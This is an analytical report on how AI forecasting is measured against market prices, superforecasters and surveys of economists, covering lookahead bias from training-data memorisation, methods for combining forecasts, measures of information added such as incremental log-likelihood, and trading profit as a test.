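The professionals could look up market prices too. If both teams start from the same price, their forecasts will be similar and the score will be close to zero, whether or not either team can forecast without the market. Suppose markets exist for 80 of 100 questions and both teams submit the market price on those. If the bots are 10 points worse on the other 20, their average score is −2, about the same as in the Spring, even though they are clearly weaker on questions without a market.

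The bots' and the professionals' forecasts became more alike. The width of the published confidence intervals implies that the score typically varied by about 42 points from question to question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only about 18 in Spring 2026. Better bots would cause this, because two accurate teams give similar answers, but so would heavier use of the same public sources or a different mix of questions. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator would have to know which sources the bots and the professionals used.

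Open tournaments give weaker evidence than the private comparison. On August 20, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, doubted a year earlier that language models could compete with top human forecasters, but now considers them close. He still describes these tournaments as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions."

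### A new human baseline

In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced new superforecaster forecasts for fall 2026, along with new dataset questions and questions that ask for a range of values instead of a yes/no probability. On November 19, Alexander (2026) still cited the July post when he wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats top human performance on ForecastBench, so his claim rested on the human forecasts from July 2024.

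New forecasts would fix the age problem, and if AI systems answered the same questions at the same time, the institute would no longer need to extrapolate. Good Judgment expects little improvement if superforecasters again work alone and answer once. If the superforecasters and the AI systems see the market price again, a tie could still mean that both relied on it. The institute would have to compare each group's forecasts with the price to find out what they added.

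## What do tests of language models on economic forecasts show?

Language models often match or beat surveys of economists on past data, but the models may have learned the outcomes in training. Live tests are rarer, and their results are less favorable to the models. In a six-month test that ended in May 2026, the best of four models only tied with the consensus, and a program that copied the consensus would have done the same.

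Some researchers measure how closely a model's forecasts resemble those of economists, which is a form of consensus scoring. Others measure how close the model's forecasts come to the published figures for growth, inflation or unemployment.

### Simulating a survey

Surveys of economists are expensive and infrequent, and their questions are hard to change. A model that gave the answers economists would give could fill the gaps between surveys, and resemblance to economists' answers is the right measure for that purpose.

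In *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (2023), Leland Bybee compared a GPT model's expectations with surveys of investors, finance chiefs and professional forecasters. The model's stock market expectations correlated with the surveys about as well as alternative survey measures did. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025), researchers had Gemma, a small Google model, forecast 14 quantities from *Wall Street Journal* articles. They first checked that its forecasts correlated with the surveys, then studied how the model formed them.

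A model that simulates economists well also reproduces their mistakes, including their failures to predict recessions. Similarity to their forecasts is therefore evidence, at most, that the model forecasts as well as they do.

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026), which covers surveys more generally, mainly cautions that polling many models can't replace polling real people. Simulations are most reliable when they draw on data from the same survey.

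### A synthetic panel of forecasters

Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, graded a model both ways. They looked up the education, jobs and employers of panelists whom the Philadelphia Fed thanks by name, then told OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to answer each survey from 1999 to 2023 as one of these people. The prompt gave the model the economic data available at the time and the panel's median forecasts from the previous quarter, and told it not to use any later information.

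The simulated forecasts were similar to the economists' and often more accurate. For growth and unemployment, the model beat the economists in 63% to 81% of the surveys. To the extent that a model improves on a survey, it fails to simulate it, so matching the economists' forecasts and beating them are different achievements.

The researchers also removed parts of the prompt to see which ones mattered.

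| Removed from the prompt | Increase in average error for real GDP |
|---|---|
| Personal details | 4–15% |
| Current economic data | 8–37% |
| Previous quarter's survey medians | 53–757% |

Much of the model's accuracy came from the economists' own earlier forecasts, which mattered more than any other input. Giving the model last quarter's medians was fair, since panelists can see them too. An evaluator could measure what the model added by comparing it with a program that makes a simple update to those medians for new data. Hansen and colleagues recommend using models to supplement human forecasters, not to replace them.

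### Beating economists on past data

In *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts* (2024), Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici had Google's PaLM forecast US inflation for 2019 to 2023. PaLM had lower squared errors than the Survey of Professional Forecasters in most years and at almost all horizons. Its forecasts also returned to 2%, the Federal Reserve's target, more slowly than the survey's did.

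The forecast that inflation would fall slowly was right for 2021 and 2022, when inflation stayed high for longer than most economists expected. We would also expect this forecast from a model whose training data described those years. Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici call the forecasts "in-sample", meaning that the test period overlaps the training data.

Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, asked GPT-4o to reproduce 50 quarterly rounds of the European Central Bank's survey, from 2013 to 2025. They used 2,368 invented personas and also collected 100 forecasts without a persona for comparison. The model and the economists were about equally accurate on inflation, growth and unemployment. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so most of the rounds took place before OpenAI trained it.

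PaLM, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o are old models, so these results show little about what current systems can do, but the method has the same weakness with newer models.

Other studies test models trained on sequences of numbers instead of text. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2024) compares several of them with established statistical methods, such as vector autoregressions, which forecast a group of series from their joint history. Because their training data doesn't include economists' commentary, models trained on numbers are less likely to absorb the consensus. They can still learn from figures that statistical agencies revised after the forecast date. *MACROCAST* (2026) presents a "vintage-consistent" model, where a vintage is the version of a data series available on a given date.

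### Remembering the outcome and the consensus

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked a language model for historical values of economic and financial variables. It often reproduced figures from before the end of its training data almost exactly, according to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025). Hiding identifying details or telling the model to respect a cutoff date did not prevent this. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025) notes that models can't recall figures from after their training data ends.

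Past survey medians are public too, so a model may have learned both what happened and what economists had expected. This can improve its scores for both accuracy and agreement with economists. Suppose economists expected 2% inflation and the actual figure was 5%. A model that vaguely remembers both numbers might answer 3%. Its error would be 2 percentage points, compared with 3 for the economists, and its answer would be 1 point from their forecast. A researcher could conclude that the model reasons like an economist and forecasts better, even though it only blended two remembered numbers.

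Hansen and colleagues' main result was that the model's forecasts were similar to the economists' but often more accurate. This is consistent with this explanation, but also with the model having real skill, so researchers need other evidence to choose between them.

### Tests for memory

The simplest way to test whether a model remembers past values is to ask for them. Hansen and colleagues did this, and their model's errors were 16 times larger than those of its forecasts for the current quarter. They took this as a sign that the model was forecasting rather than remembering. But the forecasting prompt contained recent data and the economists' last medians, which on their own bring any forecast close to the right number. A model that fails to recall an exact figure can also still have learned that the economy collapsed in late 2008, which is enough to improve a forecast.

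*Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026), a study based on prediction markets, asked models whether they recognized each resolved event. A model that said yes had to give details, such as a date or final score, that it could only know from memory. These details make a false claim of recognition easier to catch, but a model may still use a memory it doesn't report.

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, did not rely on the model's own explanation of its forecasts. One of their prompts sets the date as May 15, 2005, gives the latest US interest rate (3.0%), growth (3.6%) and inflation (3.5%), and tells the model not to use any other knowledge from after May 2002. It then asks for the Federal Reserve's rate a year later. Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, reasoned from the rate increases of the 1990s and answered 5.0%, the actual rate in May 2006. One correct answer could come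 from luck or good reasoning, and the model's explanation doesn't show which.

The main test changes only the date. The figures and the 2002 limit on information stay the same, but "today" becomes a day long after the model's release. A model that uses only the permitted information should give the same spread of forecasts. If the forecasts differ, the model is probably drawing on what it knows about 2005 and 2006. However, a 3% interest rate could mean something else decades later, which might justify a different forecast, so failing the test is strong evidence of a problem but doesn't prove recall.

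A companion test lets the model use its knowledge up to the forecast date and measures whether knowing the background of a period, such as policy debates and news reports, gives it an advantage. A model has much more of this background for 2005 than for next year, so a backtest can overstate future accuracy even if the model never learned the outcome. None of the models passed either test, and Eliseev and Seleznev point out that passing would not have ruled out these problems.

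Crane, Karra and Soto, whose work Eliseev and Seleznev describe, found another sign of memory. When asked about past US growth, models gave a mixture of early and revised figures. Crane, Karra and Soto also used a statistical test to look for traces of the next quarter in a model's figure for the current one. Suppose growth was 2% in one quarter, economists expected 2% in the next, and the economy instead shrank by 1%. A model that recalls 1.5% for the first quarter may be mixing in the second. One such error is weak evidence, but if a model's errors regularly lean toward surprises that nobody could have predicted, it has seen the later data.

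The test assumes that economists had used all the available evidence, so the surprises were unpredictable. But the studies of anchoring and slow revisions found that consensus errors are sometimes predictable, which weakens the test.

### Live forecasts

A language model cannot have seen the official figure in its training data if it makes its forecast before the figure exists. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, collected ChatGPT's inflation forecasts in real time. Its forecasts in simulated backtests were comparable to existing benchmarks, but its live forecasts were mostly inaccurate and out of date. Paredes (2025), commenting at a Bank of Spain conference, called Hansen and colleagues' results for 2024, after their model's training data ended, "mixed".

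Models that can search the web have done better. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, had four of them estimate 16 US indicators every hour until the official release. The releases ran from December 2025 to May 2026, and the consensus was the median of Bloomberg's survey of economists. The score works as follows:

1. Subtract the consensus from the model's last estimate, to get the surprise the model expects.
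2. Multiply it by the effect that such surprises have had on US stock prices since 2010.
3. Compare the predicted price move with the actual one, from five minutes before the release to 30 minutes after.
4. Compare the model's total squared error, M, with that of the consensus, C, which always predicts no move. The score is (C − M) / (C + M).

A model that copies the consensus scores exactly 0. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest, at +0.004, so its squared error was 0.8% smaller than the consensus forecast's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other models scored below 0.

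The score is hard to interpret because stock prices also move for reasons other than surprises in the economic figures. If surprises explained 10% of the price moves, even a model that forecast every figure exactly would score only about 0.05. The models did better than the consensus on production and housing, and worse on inflation and consumer spending. Consumer prices, retail sales and a second price index accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall.

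Zhao and colleagues also simulated hourly $1 bets at prediction-market prices. Three of the four models beat the Atlanta Fed's estimate of economic growth, but the consensus and the Cleveland Fed both beat all four models on inflation. GPT-5's 1,423 bets on first-quarter growth all depended on the same growth figure, so they are a much smaller sample than their number implies.

### Was GPT-5 copying the consensus?

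The prompt told the models to look up expert consensus, among other things, so they may have copied it. Zhao and colleagues ran three tests for copying.

| Measure | What copying would produce | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between a model's last estimate and the consensus | Close to 0 | Median of 0.42 times the typical surprise |
| Correlation between daily changes in a model's estimate and in public forecasts | 0.8 to 1.0 | Median size of 0.11, as often negative as positive |
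| GPT-5's largest revisions | Cluster around updates of the Federal Reserve banks' estimates | No clustering |

This is good evidence against plain copying, but it doesn't rule out partial reliance on the consensus. Bloomberg's survey is behind a paywall, but other sites publish consensus forecasts. Two of those sites made up 5% of the sources GPT-5 cited in a later sample, while official statistics made up 62%.

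The tests also can't distinguish independent judgment from noise. A program that added a random error of about 0.62 times the typical surprise to the consensus would show the same median gap, and its hourly changes would be largely unrelated to anyone else's. But it would score worse than the consensus. A model whose forecasts differ from the consensus but score as well must be getting something right that the consensus gets wrong. GPT-5 may have done so, but its score is too close to 0 to tell, and the published gap covers all four models together.

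One episode shows how hard it is to trace the sources of a model's forecast. On April 8, 2026, GPT-5's estimate of March inflation rose from about 2.7% to about 3%. The official figure, released two days later, was 3.3%. Zhao and colleagues link the jump to that day's report on gasoline stocks and to Federal Reserve minutes. Bloomberg usually starts publishing its consensus in the last week before a release, so economists' previews could also have been appearing then.

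In July and August 2026, the researchers compared several setups of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A single model scored −0.080, and a team in which one agent researched and another checked scored +0.020. The team stayed much closer to the consensus. The surprises it predicted averaged 0.26 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.97 for those the single model predicted and 0.62 for those that occurred. The team also predicted the right direction on 54% of releases, compared with 38% for the single model.

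Leaving the consensus is profitable only for a forecaster who is right often enough. If every actual surprise has size b, and a forecaster departs from the consensus by a and picks the right direction with probability h, the expected squared error is

b² + a² − 2ab(2h − 1)

This is smaller than the consensus error, b², only when a is less than 2b(2h − 1). With b = 0.62 and h = 0.54, the limit is about 0.10, well below the team's 0.26. The team must therefore have done better than average on the releases that counted most, but two months of 16 indicators are too few to tell whether that was skill or luck.

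### The Federal Reserve test

The *Financial Times* backtest of Federal Reserve decisions, published in July 2026, also ended in a tie between the market and an AI system that relied on market trackers. According to Good Judgment, whose forecasters came out ahead, the newspaper wrote that the system "at least does not perform worse" but can't yet identify where the market is wrong. The Federal Reserve holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test covered at most 14 decisions, too few to detect a small advantage.

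An earlier *Financial Times* comparison found superforecasters 30% more accurate than futures markets on the Federal Reserve's decisions in 2024 and 2025, according to Good Judgment's *Alternative data*. Human forecasters have apparently improved on this consensus, so a better result than the system's tie was possible.

Decisions on which the market was badly wrong would be the most informative. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, futures prices swung toward an end to the Federal Reserve's rate increases, but the Fed then raised rates three more times. The episode is now useless for backtesting current models, because their training data include the outcome.

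### The Czech central bank's comparison

Since 2023, the Czech National Bank has compared an AI system's forecasts of the current quarter's economic growth with those of its own economists, both using the same data on the same day. The AI system's average error was 0.22 percentage points and the economists' was 0.21, according to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), a report on a speech by the bank's governor.

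The machine is a random forest, not a language model. It averages 1,000 simple forecasting models, each using a random part of a dataset that includes weekly figures on electricity use and truck traffic. It can't have learned the consensus from commentary, and it can't have memorized the outcomes because the bank ran the comparison live.

Two forecasts can be almost equally accurate without making the same mistakes. The table shows what would happen if the bank averaged the two forecasts, assuming that the published errors are typical (root mean square) errors and that neither forecast is biased.

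| Correlation between the two sets of errors | Typical gap between the forecasts | Typical error of their average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.215 |

If the two forecasts' errors are unrelated, their average would be more accurate than either forecast, and both are worth keeping. If the errors are almost the same, the bank could drop one forecast and lose nothing in an ordinary quarter, but agreement between them would give no reassurance before a slump. The bank could find out how similar the errors are by publishing both series of forecasts.

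The errors are probably related, because the economists combined all of the bank's models with their own judgment. If the random forest was among those models, its mistakes could pass into their forecast. The IMF and private forecasters were also about as accurate as each other, and they missed the same recessions. At most 15 quarters have passed since the comparison began, too few for an average to show how either side would do in a crisis.

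### A herding test for models

Of these studies, Zhao and colleagues' copying tests are the most similar to a herding test, but they measure closeness and timing, not whether a model's errors lean toward the consensus. The overshooting test that researchers use on economists would show this. It calculates the share of forecasts, S, that miss on the side away from the consensus, and an S below one half suggests herding.

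The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 give a rough idea of what the test would find. A forecast on the wrong side of the consensus always misses in the direction away from the consensus. The single model picked the right direction on only 38% of releases, so its S was probably at least 0.62, which points to anti-herding. This is weak evidence, because the standard error would be about 0.09 with about 30 releases. For the team, the same reasoning gives only a minimum of 0.46, which is consistent with either herding or anti-herding.

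As with economists, overreaction to news could explain anti-herding in a model. Researchers can investigate this more easily with a model than with a person:

1. Choose releases from after the end of the model's training data, and record the latest consensus before each one.
2. Run the model many times on each release and average the answers, so that random variation between runs doesn't look like anti-herding.
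3. Calculate S for the averages.
4. Repeat the runs with the consensus hidden, and again with a false one, to see how much the model's forecasts depend on it.

The first step matters because remembering outcomes can look like herding. Suppose a model faintly remembers the outcome and forecasts a number between the consensus and the truth, such as 3% when the consensus was 2% and the outcome was 5%. If it did this every time, its forecasts would never overshoot the outcome, so S would be 0, the strongest possible sign of herding, even though every forecast had moved away from the consensus.

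## Do AI forecasts contain information the consensus lacks?

Some AI forecasts contain information that the consensus lacks, but researchers have measured only small amounts of it. On ForecastBench's market questions, language models added almost no information beyond the market price between July 2024 and May 2026, and newer models added no more than older ones. A system that could search the news was less accurate than the prices on heavily traded markets, but combining its forecasts with those prices gave an average squared error about 4% lower than that of the prices alone.

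Researchers can't tell from accuracy scores whether an AI forecast adds information to the consensus, so they measure how much better the two together predict outcomes than the consensus alone.

### Combining two forecasts

The basic method, which Bates and Granger described in 1969, is to take a weighted average of two forecasts and choose the weights that minimize its error. If one forecast gets all the weight, the other doesn't improve the average.

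In the earlier example, the consensus has a typical error of 1.0 percentage point and an independent forecaster has a typical error of 0.8. If their errors are unrelated, the best weights are proportional to 1 divided by the squared error, which gives 39% to the consensus and 61% to the forecaster. The combination has a typical error of about 0.62, lower than either forecast alone. The copier who adds random noise to the consensus gets a weight of zero, so the combination's error stays at 1.0.

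If C and F are the typical errors of the consensus and the forecaster, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the best weight on the forecaster is

(C² − ρCF) / (C² + F² − 2ρCF)

The table applies this to a forecaster who is less accurate than the consensus, with a typical error of 1.25 against 1.0.

| Correlation between the errors | Best weight on the forecaster | Typical error of the combination |
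|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | −40% | 0.97 |

The weaker forecaster gets a positive weight if the correlation is below C/F, which is 0.8 here. In the last row, the forecaster tends to make the same mistakes as the consensus, but larger, so the best combination gives it a negative weight.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, worked out the equivalent rule for probabilities. Start at the market price and move some fraction of the way toward the model's forecast. Call the forecast minus the price the disagreement, and the price minus the outcome the price's error. The fraction that gives the lowest Brier score is

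− average of (disagreement × price's error) / average of (disagreement²)

Suppose the market price is 60% on 200 questions. A model forecasts 80% on half of them, of which 65% happen, and 40% on the other half, of which 55% happen. The model's Brier score is 0.26, worse than the price's 0.24. But the best fraction of the way to move from the price toward the model's forecast is a quarter, which gives forecasts of 65% and 55% and lowers the score to 0.2375. The model's forecasts were too far from the price but in the right direction, so they could still help a user who already had the price. If events had happened equally often in the two halves, the best fraction would have been zero, however much the model's forecasts differed from the price.

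### Measuring what a forecast adds

A weighted average takes the price at face value, while a regression can also correct prices that are consistently too cautious or too bold. The economists Ray Fair and Robert Shiller compared forecasts in 1989 by using both to explain the outcomes in a single regression. If the second forecast improves nothing, the first "encompasses" it. For yes/no questions, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* uses this version:

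log-odds of yes = a + b × (log-odds of the price) + c × (log-odds of the forecast)

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and a, b and c are the numbers that best fit the outcomes. A value of c near zero suggests that the AI forecast adds no information to the consensus.

In practice c is unreliable, because many combinations of b and c fit almost equally well when the forecast is close to the price. Vaticinus Research compared 46 pairs of model setups that differed only in whether the prompt contained the price. Including the price lowered c by a median of 0.19, but the forecast and the price together predicted the outcomes just as well, so the lower c did not mean that the models had stopped contributing.

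The incremental log-likelihood avoids this problem by measuring the improvement in prediction directly:

1. Fit the formula with the price alone.
2. Fit it again with the forecast included.
3. For each version, average the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened.
4. Subtract the first average from the second.

The gain is measured in nats, and 0.01 nats means about 1% more probability on the actual outcome. The model that exaggerated in the example above adds 0.005 nats, even though its Brier score is worse than the price's. A model that copies the price exactly adds zero.

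Any extra input, even random numbers, improves the fit to the questions used for fitting. With N questions, a useless forecast appears to add 1/(2N) nats on average, which is 0.002 for 250 questions and 0.018 for 28. Vaticinus subtracts this amount from every result.

### Why subtracting the price's score doesn't change the ranking

One seemingly simple way to rank forecasters is to subtract each one's Brier score from the market price's. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a benchmark of AI agents on Polymarket questions, calls this difference the Alpha Score. If the price is 60%, an agent says 80% and the event happens, the agent scores 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. An agent that repeats the price scores 0.

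But when all the forecasters answer the same questions, subtracting the price's score shifts every forecaster's score by the same amount and leaves the order unchanged. The table shows the top three of 130 model setups in ForecastBench's July 2024 round, as Vaticinus calculated them, with a copier added for comparison.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Price's score minus forecaster's | Nats added to the price |
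|---|---|---|---|
| Copier of the price | 0.069 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.100 | −0.030 | −0.0005 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.113 | −0.043 | −0.0002 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.115 | −0.046 | 0.0030 |

All 130 setups did worse than the market price, and 14 of the top 15 had that price in their prompts. A leaderboard ranking models by the difference between their scores and the market's would therefore have put GPT-4o first because it trailed the market by the least, although it added no measurable information to the price.

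Subtraction can change the ranking when forecasters answer different questions, because it corrects for question difficulty, much as ForecastBench's adjustment does. Correcting for difficulty does not measure a forecaster's contribution, however. Vaticinus proved that once a statistical model has adjusted for each question's difficulty, the ranking is the same with or without the subtraction.

The difference is still useful because, like the copier line that Dominus drew on ForecastBench, it shows when a forecaster does better than the price. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculated that an evaluator needs about 350 resolved forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02, and about four times as many to detect 0.01. An advantage of 0.02 is large, because even a forecaster who knew every event's true probability would gain that much only if prices were typically wrong by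 14 percentage points.

### Two years of models on ForecastBench

Vaticinus applied the incremental log-likelihood to 25 ForecastBench rounds, from July 2024 to May 2026. The data cover about 371,000 forecasts on resolved market questions, by models from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 generations.

| Group | Nats added to the price |
|---|---|
| Models, all 25 rounds | 0.001 |
| Superforecasters, July 2024 round | 0.091 |
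| Models, on the superforecasters' 56 questions | −0.003 |
| Superforecasters, on the same 56 questions | 0.084 |

Adding the models' forecasts to the price raised the probability given to the actual outcomes by about 0.1% on average, while adding the superforecasters' raised it by nearly 10%. The models' contribution fell slightly over time, by 0.004 nats a year (95% interval −0.008 to −0.002). It was 0.0014 nats for models released up to mid-2024 and −0.0024 for those released in 2026. The contribution can be negative because the estimate subtracts a correction for small samples.

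Vaticinus suggests that better models follow the market price more closely instead of finding information it lacks. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* also found no gain from newer versions when models were given only the question. On events after their training data ended, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for a forecast that always gave the average frequency of "yes". Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1 on the same questions. The study had no market prices, so it can help show whether newer versions forecast better, but not whether they would add information to a price.

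### How far the ForecastBench result goes

Vaticinus develops forecasting systems, so it stands to benefit from showing that general-purpose models add little. But its main result is easy to check because the forecasts are public and it released its code.

A bigger limit is that most of the models had no tools for looking things up, though ForecastBench gave some of them news articles. The outside systems that developers enter in the benchmark, many of which can search, added 0.004 nats on average. Their lead over the standard models disappeared when Vaticinus left out the best single round. Some of these systems could also have found newer prices on the web.

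The evidence on recent models is also limited. The number of resolved market questions per round fell from about 250 in 2024–25 to between 40 and 100 in 2026, and short-term questions resolve first. The downward trend may therefore reflect the mix of questions as much as the models.

The human figure comes from one round with 23 superforecasters and 56 questions. On those questions, the superforecasters contributed 0.087 nats more than the models, with a 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.177, so the true gap could be about twice the estimate or close to zero.

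The superforecasters may also have benefited from being compared with an out-of-date price. Vaticinus gives the market a Brier score of 0.131 on the 56 questions, while Dominus calculated 0.100 on nearly the same set using the price on the due date. The superforecasters' scores in the two analyses are close, at 0.087 and 0.083. Vaticinus appears to have used the older price from the prompts, so some of the information the superforecasters added was probably news that the market price also reflected by the time forecasts were due.

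A ranking of individual models by these figures would mostly reflect luck. When Vaticinus split each round's questions into random halves, the Brier rankings from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.22 for rankings by the coefficient c and 0.09 for rankings by incremental log-likelihood. The measures still work for groups of models, where thousands of forecasts can be pooled.

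### A weaker system that improved market prices

*AIA Forecaster*, the November 2025 report from a laboratory at the hedge fund Bridgewater, tested a system in which several agents search the news and a supervising agent investigates their disagreements before making the final forecast. The researchers chose 322 markets on politics, economics and technology that resolved between April and May 2025 and had at least 5,000 contracts traded. They forecast each market at five dates.

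| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.126 |
| Market price | 0.111 |
| Best weighted average of the two | 0.106 |

The best weighted average gave the system a weight of 33%, with a 95% interval of 12% to 47%. If the system had added no information, its weight would have been near zero.

This was a backtest, and the news search sometimes returned articles written after the forecast date. The researchers estimated that 1.65% of search results contained information from after that date. In a separate test on ForecastBench questions, the system's score barely changed when they discarded every forecast they suspected of leakage. But even a little leakage could matter here, because the whole gain is only 0.005 and leaked outcomes would improve the combined forecast just as information the market lacks would. The researchers also compared the combination with the raw market price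 instead of a recalibrated one, so part of the gain may come from moving overconfident prices closer to 50%.

They therefore ran a small live test in August 2025, in which leakage was impossible. On 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but the sample was too small to tell the two apart. They scored forecasts for another 1,750 markets, which were still open, against the current price. This measures agreement with the consensus, so it can't show whether the forecasts contained information the market price lacked.

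Tiwari and colleagues found a similar gain with weaker models. They asked four freely available models, from OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Llama families, to forecast 4,974 resolved questions without search and without seeing any other forecast. A program learned from earlier questions how much weight to give each model for each source of questions. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than the existing forecast's, which came from a market, a crowd or a statistical method, but adding the models improved the existing forecast by 3.35% (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%).

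Tiwari and colleagues recalibrated the existing forecasts before comparing them with the models' forecasts, so fixing a simple bias in the existing forecasts doesn't count in a model's favor. But the models made their forecasts after the events had happened. The researchers required each model's training data to end at least 31 days before the forecast date, though they acknowledge that this can't rule out leakage.

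Models could add about half as much to the existing forecast when they were shown it first. A model that has seen the forecast shifts its own toward it and loses some of the disagreement that made the model useful.

### Prophet Arena's near tie with the market

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, compared models with market prices on 1,367 events from the exchange Kalshi. All the models received the same news summaries and the latest prices. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184, against 0.187 for the market, with margins of error of about 0.006 each. The other four models highlighted in the paper did worse than the market.

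Copying the market price could explain a tie with the market, but the models did not copy it exactly. On markets that resolved "yes", most models gave probabilities below the price, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave less certain forecasts even when the price implied near certainty.

GPT-5's small lead may come from calibration. On average, its probabilities were 4.2 percentage points away from how often events happened, compared with 6.9 points for the market. Squaring those gaps gives 0.002 and 0.005, and the difference of 0.003 is as large as GPT-5's lead. This rough calculation suggests that a formula for recalibrating market prices might have done as well as GPT-5.

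Yang and colleagues also calculated each model's return from betting $1 on every market, on whichever side its forecast favored relative to the price. Betting on GPT-5's forecasts would have returned 94 cents per dollar, and betting on the market's own probabilities would have returned 90 cents. This is a harsh test because it requires a bet even where the model barely disagrees with the price, so a model with real information about a tenth of the markets could still lose money.

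### How both findings can hold

The studies report their results in different units, so the second and third rows of the table use a conversion. For well-calibrated forecasts, a 1% cut in the Brier score corresponds to roughly 0.005 nats, as in the example of the model that exaggerated.

| Forecaster | Mainly able to search? | What the forecasts improved on | Approximate nats added |
|---|---|---|---|
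| ForecastBench models | No | Prices and crowd forecasts | 0.001 |
| Tiwari and colleagues' four models combined | No | Markets, crowds and statistical forecasts | 0.02 |
| AIA Forecaster | Yes | Heavily traded markets | 0.02 |
| Superforecasters | Yes | Prices in July 2024 | 0.09 |

The AIA results show how much search matters. The researchers tested their system on 76 ForecastBench market questions, with and without search and with and without the market price, and blocked the main prediction-market sites so the system couldn't look up prices itself.

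| What the model received | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Neither search nor price | 0.116 |
| Price only | 0.103 |
| Search only | 0.085 |
| Search and price | 0.075 |
| For comparison, the price itself | 0.096 |

A model given the market price but no search did worse than the price alone, much like the models in the Vaticinus data. With search, it beat the price even without seeing it. This is unsurprising, since a model without search rarely has information that today's traders lack when its training data ended months ago. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared the average forecast of several models without search to Manifold's prices from the date when the latest model's training data ended. The models' Brier score was still about twice as high (lower is better).

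Tiwari and colleagues' models may have added more than ForecastBench's because the two studies measured different things. Vaticinus averaged the contributions of single models, while Tiwari and colleagues combined four models and learned how to correct each source. Their models also made forecasts in hindsight, unlike ForecastBench's, so any undetected leakage would inflate their result. Search can't explain the difference, because neither set of models could rely on it.

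The results also depend on which questions are chosen and when the forecasts are made. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices close to 0% or 100%, which leaves forecasters little to add. The AIA study left out sports and weather and chose topics on which reading the news helps, whereas three-quarters of Prophet Arena's events were sports. In Prophet Arena, some models beat the market when an event was far off, but market prices adjusted faster to late news and were more accurate in the last hours.

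Models also seem to add more to the consensus where few people trade. Tiwari and colleagues found that the models' corrections were larger in thin markets and small crowds. Vaticinus calls its prices liquid, but some come from Metaculus, which has no trading, and Manifold, where people bet play money. It's therefore hard to say whether the paper's near-zero result reflects efficient prices or weak models.

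In *Performance of Large Language Models in Prediction Markets*, a master's thesis covering 53 Polymarket markets, Halldórsson (2026) found that models came closest to matching the price's accuracy in the least traded third. The median gap in Brier score there was between 0.003 and 0.005, while in busier markets it was typically more than 0.07. But simple averages of the models' forecasts and the price were less accurate than the price alone at every stage of a market's life.

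That last result need not contradict the AIA finding, because Halldórsson compared medians, and a mixture can score better than the market on average but worse on the median question. Suppose the price is 95%, while the true chance and the mixture's forecast are both 90%. The event happens nine times out of ten, and the mixture then scores worse by 0.0075. The tenth time, it scores better by 0.0925. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) also reports that combining a model's forecast with the market's probability improved predictions, in markets where people bet on whether a speaker will use a particular word.

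### Trading profit as a test

A forecaster that copies the market price never disagrees with it, so it has no reason to trade. A trader who makes money over many bets, after costs, must have been right on some questions where the price was wrong.

Trading costs make profit a stricter test than a Brier score. In the earlier Polymarket example, the displayed price is 37%, but a "Yes" share costs 40 cents. A forecaster who correctly puts the chance at 39% is more accurate than the market but would lose an average of one cent on each share bought at 40. A trade is profitable on average only if the displayed price is wrong by more than the difference between it and the price paid, plus fees.

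Profit is also a noisy test. A trader who pays 50 cents for shares that win 55% of the time earns an average of 5 cents per share, but each bet wins or loses 50 cents per share. It takes about 400 independent bets for the average profit to reach twice its standard error, and about 1,100 if trading costs reduce the average profit to 3 cents.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object that profit mixes forecasting with timing, bet sizes and appetite for risk. A much less accurate forecaster can also earn more. Suppose the market price is 50% and the true chance is 60%. A forecaster who says 100% has an expected Brier score of 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 of a forecaster who says 49%. But the first buys "Yes" and earns 20% on average, while the second buys "No" and loses 20% on average.

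Some trading profits require no forecasting. A program can compare prices on two exchanges and buy on the one that updates more slowly, which amounts to copying one consensus to bet against another. Halldórsson found that buying the favorite in every market made money. The best combination of models and prices earned 9.8 cents a trade on the data used to build it, but only 0.7 cents on markets outside that data. The favorite-buying rule made almost four times as much in total. The simulated trades excluded costs, and a one-cent fee would have eliminated the combination's profit.

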